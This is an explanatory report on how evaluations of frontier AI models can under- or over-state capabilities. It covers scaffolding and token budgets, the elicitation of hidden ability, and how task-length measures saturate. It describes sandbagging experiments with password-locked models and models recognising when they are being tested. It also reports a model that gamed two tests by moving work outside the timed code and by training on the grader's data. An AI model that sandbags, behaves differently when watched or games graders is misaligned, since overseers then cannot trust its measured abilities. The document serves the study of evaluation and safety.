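A better test setup sometimes adds more to a score than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special setup to reach that score. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes.

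ARC Prize explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations to fit. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Its scores in the standard setup fell as low as 17.5 per cent, depending on how much the testers let it reason, while every score in the adapted setup was above 96 per cent.

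An adapted setup added 37 points to one model's score, while an upgrade to the model two months later added fewer than eight in the standard setup. The adapted setup did not take more computation. Its run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run, and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both setups.

OpenAI had found the cause in July while investigating why an older model did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised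 old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so its customers had access to a more capable system than the one on the leaderboard. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard setup, which lets it compare all companies' models through the same simple interface, but it now publishes both results. A policy could likewise use a fixed setup to measure how much a new model improves on the last one, and the best available setup to judge whether the system has reached a capability threshold.

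Tools can change how a model solves problems. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A safety review should measure this combined performance, because people who misuse a model will have tools too.

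None of these changes affects training compute or pretraining loss, and a capability index changes only if someone reruns the benchmarks in the new setup. The 37-point gain probably depends partly on the test, since remembering earlier moves matters more in a long game than in answering a chemistry question. It doesn't imply a similar gain in a dangerous skill.

### Larger inference budgets

The simplest way to get more from a finished model is to let it work longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this effect most systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it became too long, and let the models submit new answers many times.

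| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
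| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a rise of about 25 per cent on software tasks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps little where a model cannot check its own work.

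The method somewhat overstates the models' abilities. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models after each submission whether it was correct. In the other half they didn't, but they still gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Nobody gets that kind of help with a real research question, but a hacker finds out at once whether a program for breaking into a computer works.

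The steadiest gains AISI finds are also in cybersecurity. Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds three points, another 12 points take 16 times as many tokens. Small samples make the exact rates uncertain. In simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

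AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models in its July 2026 analysis, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so someone who paid for more tokens could get the equivalent of about 13 months of progress from a model that reviewers had already tested.

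This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI finds that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the simulated network attacks takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI knows that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but keeps it for some tests because with a higher limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

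Newer models benefit more from large token budgets, mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. Progress therefore appears faster when tests allow more tokens. For models released in the year before the analysis, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A review trigger based on acceleration could miss a real speed-up if its tests kept a small budget for too long.

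A larger inference budget changes neither a model's measured training compute nor its pretraining loss. The developer may not control this budget, because customers can often pay to run a model for longer.

### What these gains cost

Money limits how far anyone can push reinforcement learning and inference. Ord estimated both limits from charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition for school students, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. The second slope is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so reinforcement learning has to grow by the square of the factor that inference would need:

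increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in inference)²

Matching the gain from 100 times more inference thus takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and matching the gain from three times more inference takes about ten times more. Ord found similar results when comparing o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5. Ord also thinks that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use more inference. In one comparison, the training slightly improved answers at a given length, but it mainly enabled the model to make good use of about 30 times more reasoning.

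Even at such poor rates, reinforcement learning was good value for developers because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that by October 2025 they had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, most gains would have to come from inference, and users pay for that each time they use the model.

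Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, but disputes two of these points. The slopes come from a few dots on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slopes. In one much smaller-scale study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one method as with another. Reinforcement learning also enables models to do some tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference.

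Epoch AI also objects that high prices don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, as companies train smaller models to match larger ones and run them more efficiently. A task that initially costs $50,000 to automate would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one. Reviewers who dismiss a dangerous result because few criminals could afford it should therefore expect more criminals to be able to afford it later. Epoch AI adds that the fall may be smaller than benchmarks suggest, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

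Models improved quickly in 2026, but that doesn't show who is right about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's pretraining loss was also falling much faster than before. Anthropic kept most of its models under 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, so it cannot have relied on the enormous increases in compute that Ord considered unaffordable. That fits Epoch AI's view that better methods make up for some of the compute, though Anthropic's pretraining was improving too.

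### Whether a trigger can register them

Counting post-training compute is the easiest fix, and it makes most sense for large-scale reinforcement learning. But it gives every operation equal weight, although the evidence above shows that some add far more capability than others. The first 1 per cent of reinforcement learning may have helped produce a gain of 15.5 points, while later tenfold increases added much less. A regulator could weight operations by their compute-equivalent gain, but it would have to test the models to find the weights, and could then use the test results directly. A separate threshold for fine-tuning, like the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in SB 1047, has the same problem. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10 per cent of the original training compute, which even for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be only about a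 third of that threshold.

Some company policies require re-testing after every three or six months of post-training. This can cover all these gains because it measures the finished system. If post-training adds a factor of three a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, it adds a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six, well below a fourfold safety buffer. But gains arrive unevenly, and a single release such as o1 can bring a large one. The new test also has to use current scaffolding and a realistic token budget. Repeating last year's test on the same model with the same software would produce last year's score, even if customers had since learned to do much more with the model.

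A more reassuring argument is that the base model limits how much any later improvement can add. This is well supported for scaffolding and inference. Davidson and colleagues note that many such techniques start to work only when a model is large enough. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it ran out of tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to continue. Testers can look for such a limit by raising the token budget until results level off, and AISI is working to define the smallest informative budget. So far, testers have often not reached the limit. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

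The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. GPT-4o's loss gave no indication that OpenAI could get another 22 points from a model with practically the same loss. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models advance about half as fast when loss stays fixed, which also suggests that a base model slows later progress but doesn't stop it. There is probably some limit, but nobody can yet calculate it from the base model, so a reviewer can't use it to rule out later gains.

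Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for those gains in advance with a safety buffer, which their estimates indicate should be large. On the tasks that benefited, most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single improvement could exceed a fourfold buffer.

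## Why dangerous-capability tests can read too low

A safety buffer can allow for abilities that a model gains after a test, but it works less well if the test missed abilities the model already had. In these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, a model, or a person working with one, attempts a harmless task that stands in for part of a real attack or accident.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes a trial in which biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. The biologists had PhD-level training but no background in weapons. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared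 with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

In cyber tests, the model usually works alone. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Autonomy tests measure skills that a model would need to escape human control, such as self-replication. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

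Passing a dangerous-capability test shows that a model has the ability, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the testers' prompts, and possesses it if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the answer. Testers can't try every prompt, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

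Safety arguments often need more than a lower bound on a model's capability. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they tend to rely on the assumption that a model which doesn't demonstrate a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this assumption holds only if the testers have brought out the model's full ability and the test task is a necessary step toward the real harm. Experts who know how attackers work may be able to defend the second condition for human misuse, but it is much harder to defend for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would take.

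### How a test misses an ability

Weak tools and prompts can make a model score well below its ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark. With the standard scaffold, it looked weaker than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had achieved 252-fold. These are best results, so luck plays some part, but the gap is large. Better handling of memory also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, where it added 37 points.

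Small faults matter most in long tasks, because they compound. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 98 per cent of the time and can't retry a failed step. It completes the attack in 52 per cent of runs (0.98³²). If a clumsy tool reduces its success at each step to 90 per cent, it completes the attack in only 3 per cent of runs. Testers who saw the second result might conclude that the model was far below the threshold, although it only needed a better tool.

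Too few attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The table compares a test of ten tries with an attacker who can make a hundred.

| Success per try | Chance that all ten test runs fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
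|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

In the middle row, the testers will see no successes more than half the time, yet the attacker is almost certain to get one. Even a model that succeeds on a quarter of its runs will fail all ten runs of a test about one time in 18.

The formula can also give too high an estimate, because tries are often not independent. A model may score 10 per cent on a set of tasks because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case repeating the tasks adds nothing. Testers can check for this by looking at the results for each task separately. Repeated tries help an attacker only if failures cause little delay or other harm and successes are easy to recognise. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without consequences, but a failed laboratory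 procedure may waste weeks and leave no clue about what went wrong.

AISI notes that testers can spend the same compute on several short attempts or on one long attempt, which gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes. A small token budget ends the long attempt early, which helps explain why AISI measured longer time horizons on cyber tasks with larger budgets.

Scores can also be low because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model may know the answers to a weapons test and still score zero. That score reflects the safeguard, which may not last. METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove such refusals, and anyone who stole the model's weights could do this. Anthropic therefore also tests a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards, and for its automated biology tests reports the highest score from any version. *AI Companies Should Report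 Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Reviewers need the results without safeguards to judge what the model can do, and the results with them to judge whether the safeguards work.

Ordinary bugs can be just as damaging. METR's (2024) example guidelines for elicitation list faults such as software that cuts off the end of the instructions, an automatic marker that gets the answer wrong and a time limit that runs out while the model waits for a free computer. While preparing the results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug in its test software that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, even if they could handle a million. The company reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and concluded that the new scores did not change its earlier judgements.

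Most of these problems are fixable, but only by skilled people with enough time, and even they may not find the model's limit. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview did no better in METR's tests than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently say how much better they might do.

Even a developer's own staff may be unsure how much more a model could do with further work. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model. Still, a reviewer who tested only the current model would not have learned what those three months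 of work might add.

### Experiments with a known answer

Nobody knows the full ability of a real model, so nobody can measure exactly how much a test missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models whose full ability they did know. These password-locked models perform well when the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The difference between the scores with and without the password is an elicitation gap of known size.

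They used models of about 7 billion parameters, most of which imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code, along with a simple artificial task. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), also used password-locked models.

Later that year, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a contest between two teams, using a larger model with 70 billion parameters (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability by deliberately underperforming in tests, which is called sandbagging. The other team had to find those two. AISI has seen models sandbag when told to, but not of their own accord.

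The second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two models with hidden abilities and wrongly suspected all three ordinary ones, partly because the first team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Changing the prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

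Training was much better at recovering the abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. The table combines results from both experiments.

| What the researchers trained the model on | Experiment | Hidden ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One good demonstration, for tasks with long answers | 2024 | Often most of it |
| Good demonstrations for multiple-choice questions | 2024 | Most of it, after a few hundred |
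| Demonstrations from a weaker model | 2024 | Only part, however many there were |
| The model's own attempts, marked right or wrong | 2024 | Most for code, much less for mathematics |
| One correct demonstration from the test itself | 2025 | All of it |
| Demonstrations from tests where the model hid nothing | 2025 | Little or none |
| Examples that discourage refusals | 2025 | Little or none |

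Fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability when the testers have correct demonstrations of the relevant task. The demonstrations don't have to cover the whole task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password. But examples from a subject they had never locked did little, which fits the later finding about other tests.

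Dangerous abilities are hard to test because good demonstrations may not exist. Few people can show a model how to carry out an expert cyberattack, and nobody can if the model's ability exceeds that of any human. Testers may use examples from an older model instead, as Anthropic did for some of its tests of Claude 3. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results weaken the conclusions from those tests, because in their experiments, training on poor examples left much of a model's ability hidden.

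The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a good answer but fails if the model almost never produces one. In the 2024 experiment, a model generated 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If one answer in a thousand is correct, a round has about a 47% chance of containing any correct answers. This is roughly what happened in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that training had few correct answers to reinforce.

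In the 2025 contest, a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The resulting false suspicions matter less for a review trigger than for an investigation, because reviewers who want to know how close a model is to a threshold can use the higher score whatever caused the increase.

A stronger reason for caution is that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than real models with hidden abilities, as both groups warn. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this concern on very small models locked from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. A real model's weak performance could have a more complicated cause than a missing password. Both experiments also used tasks that are easy to mark, whereas many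 dangerous tasks are open-ended. The experiments support fine-tuning as the best available method, but they can't show that it brings out all of a frontier model's abilities.

### What testers should do about it

METR's guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what someone could get from the model with moderate effort, even if the testers don't make all of that effort themselves. Testers start with basic fine-tuning, the best scaffolding available and suitable tools. They then run the model on practice tasks, examine its failures and address each one according to its cause.

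METR calls a failure spurious if it has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals, crashes and answers the model submitted without checking. Testers should fix these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count against the model. Some habits help on one task and hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. METR lets testers treat these as either spurious or real, as long as they tried to fix the worst of them during practice.

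Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 20 final runs, fails 5 because of refusals and crashes, and fails 7 because of poor reasoning. The raw score is 40 per cent. Counting the five spurious failures as successes raises it to 65 per cent, which could easily determine whether a trigger fires. This probably overcorrects a little, because the model might have failed some of those runs anyway. Rerunning them would give a more accurate figure but would take longer.

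Under the guidelines, testers should also read every final run that fell short of the best result and explain why it did. They should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally a second team should later try to do so. A low success rate on easy tasks is a warning sign of poor elicitation. METR describes all this as informed guesswork, and when it published the guidelines in 2024, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

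AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers similar ground but focuses more on experimental design. It recommends starting with a baseline and a pilot study, using prompts that ask the model to reason step by step, and reporting methods that failed so that other researchers don't repeat them. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is part science and part craft, and that methods often transfer badly between models and tasks. The best setup for last year's model may therefore work poorly on this year's, and a developer that reuses it to save time could mistake low scores caused by outdated methods for slow progress.

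### Models that recognise tests

All these repairs assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This assumption has become harder to make because models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 746 interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a record looked like a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one sometimes did little better than chance with another.

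The score used, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was also that company's best at recognising tests. Several newer models have come out since and may well recognise tests even more reliably.

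The exact figures depend on the method. GPT-5.4 classified almost none of a set of software tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but about nine in ten when they asked where the tasks came from. Models also tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other companies' models. The identity of the model in the record accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would account for none.

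Models may recognise a test when asked but not notice it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly. Models' written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

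*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, with an AUROC above 0.7. In experiments that Li and colleagues review, strengthening or suppressing this internal signal changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. This is good evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's results, at least in those tests.

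Most of this evidence concerns models' behavior, not their capabilities. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A model that recognizes a capability test could score lower because it puts less effort into a task that seems artificial, or higher because it looks for the answer key. Nobody has yet measured how often models act on this recognition without being prompted to. Until someone does, a low score may mean that the model recognized the test and tried less hard, a possibility that better tools and larger budgets would not rule out.

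More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make. One proposal is to delete the model's last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected the ratings even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend publishing a recognition score next to each safety result, so that reviewers know how much to trust it. Where good demonstrations exist, testers can also fine-tune the model on the task and check whether its score rises.

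### How much effort is too much

The opposite concern is that heavy elicitation produces scores that no real user would achieve. Some of the methods above do inflate results. Suppose a developer gives a 100-question test to five versions of a model, each of which would answer half the questions correctly in the long run. Each score varies by about five points through luck alone, so the highest of the five will on average be nearly six points too high. METR also warns that testers can tune a model so closely to their practice tasks that its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

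Models can also earn points without having the ability being tested. In a test of speeding up AI training, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic caught both and excluded those runs, but a less careful reader of the transcripts could have recorded a large jump in capability.

Even a genuine high score may overstate the danger, because a test usually covers only part of the real task. Anthropic stresses that someone with a perfect written protocol for the virology procedure would still have great difficulty carrying it out in a laboratory. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do in the test, but not on the harm people could do with it.

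AISI addresses this by matching the elicitation to the likely adversary. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A test with the safeguards on and fairly simple prompts is realistic for a novice with an ordinary subscription. A state that had stolen the model could fine-tune it, remove the refusals and pay for very long runs, so testers worried about theft should do the same. If the model's weights are public, anyone with modest skills can do much of this, so reviewers learn little from testing the safeguarded version.

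This answer is sound, but it justifies less restraint than it may seem to. METR points out that when a company releases a model widely, many users try different ways of getting more out of it. Testers therefore have to match the most successful of those users, whose methods others can copy, and a small team with a few weeks is more likely to fall short of them than to surpass them. The harm from overestimating also depends on how the score is used. If it only triggers a review, an inflated score wastes some of the reviewers' time, and they can still ask which adversaries could reproduce it before they decide on safeguards.

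The likely adversary also changes as computation gets cheaper and good scaffolding spreads, because ordinary users can then do what once took a specialist team. AISI thinks elicitation experiments could therefore be an inexpensive way to forecast later capabilities, though it is still investigating the idea. If it works, a score higher than today's users could realistically get from a model would give reviewers some of the lead time that a trigger is supposed to provide.

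## Tests that become too easy and results that settle nothing

Better elicitation raises scores, but high scores create another problem, which evaluators call saturation. A saturated test, like the nearly completed benchmarks in a capability index, gives little more than a lower bound on a model's capability. A trigger based on a saturated test still fires, but it does so for every new model, whether the model has just reached the capability threshold or is far beyond it.

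### How METR measures task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. Task length has no natural maximum, so this measure should saturate less easily than a benchmark scored out of 100.

To estimate it, METR first has skilled professionals attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, mostly long ones, it has only an estimate of the human time. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time:

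p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. To find the margin of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the resulting horizons.

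METR (2026) warns against common misreadings of time horizons. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, so the figure does not mean that people can safely delegate such tasks to it. Nor does it mean that the model works alone for four hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. The figure also applies only to the kind of task tested, mainly software and research. On tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A policy with a trigger at, say, 40 hours would have to specify the kind of work and the success rate.

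### Where the tasks run out

The horizon has no maximum, but METR's set of tasks does. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and β is 1. The formula then gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks completed, out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 24 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

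Near the middle, one more success adds eight hours. Near the top, it adds 80 hours, and then the estimate becomes meaningless. METR's real calculation fits all the tasks together, which softens the effect, but the shortage of long tasks causes the same trouble. These are its results for three Claude models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
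| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, so on this measure the two models might be equally capable. Other tests separate them clearly. On the 32-step simulated network attack, AISI found that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview's true horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, because it passed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic equates with more than 40 hours of expert work. Three tasks are thin evidence, but a horizon above 40 hours falls within METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take even the Opus 4.6 figure literally, and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities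 (again)* (2026) that it had become very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range.

The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a pace of one doubling every four months, which makes the gap equal to 11 months of progress. The gap is 16 to 19 months at METR's older long-run estimate of one doubling every six to seven months. Few safety policies could work with that much uncertainty about when a model crossed a threshold.

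Two outside analyses suggest that the true uncertainty is larger still. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the intervals became 14 per cent wider. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. It found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

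The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Task length is therefore better suited to a trigger based on the pace of progress than to one based on a fixed number of hours. Capability indices also suit pace-based triggers better than fixed ones. But a reviewer who knows only the pace doesn't know whether the latest model has crossed the threshold. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short.

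### Why longer tasks are not enough

METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of labor, not counting people who fail. The original study had only about 170 tasks because METR put quality ahead of quantity. Most work that takes people months also involves colleagues and feedback, while METR's original tasks are self-contained. METR had no tasks in which the model deals with a manager, so it is unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean.

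In the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics. It remains unclear how far those gains carry over to work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing a research direction.

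METR pointed out in January that developers can use anything a computer can mark as a training environment. A test that a computer can mark therefore resembles the tasks on which models train most heavily, and it will tend to saturate early and overstate their abilities. A test of judgement avoids this, but experts have to mark it.

METR tried such tests in the update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design test has the opposite problem from saturation, because if every model scores zero, the test can't show which is closest to success. A trigger based on it would therefore give no warning until the first useful design appeared.

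Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to forecast how much research AI will automate. It is less reassuring about dangers such as hacking, because an attacker's task is often as easy to check as a benchmark task.

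### From no successes to nothing but successes

A hard test can give little warning before models solve it reliably, as a cybersecurity result from December 2026 shows. AISI had built a series of simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that were harder than its 32-step attack, and the hardest was Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

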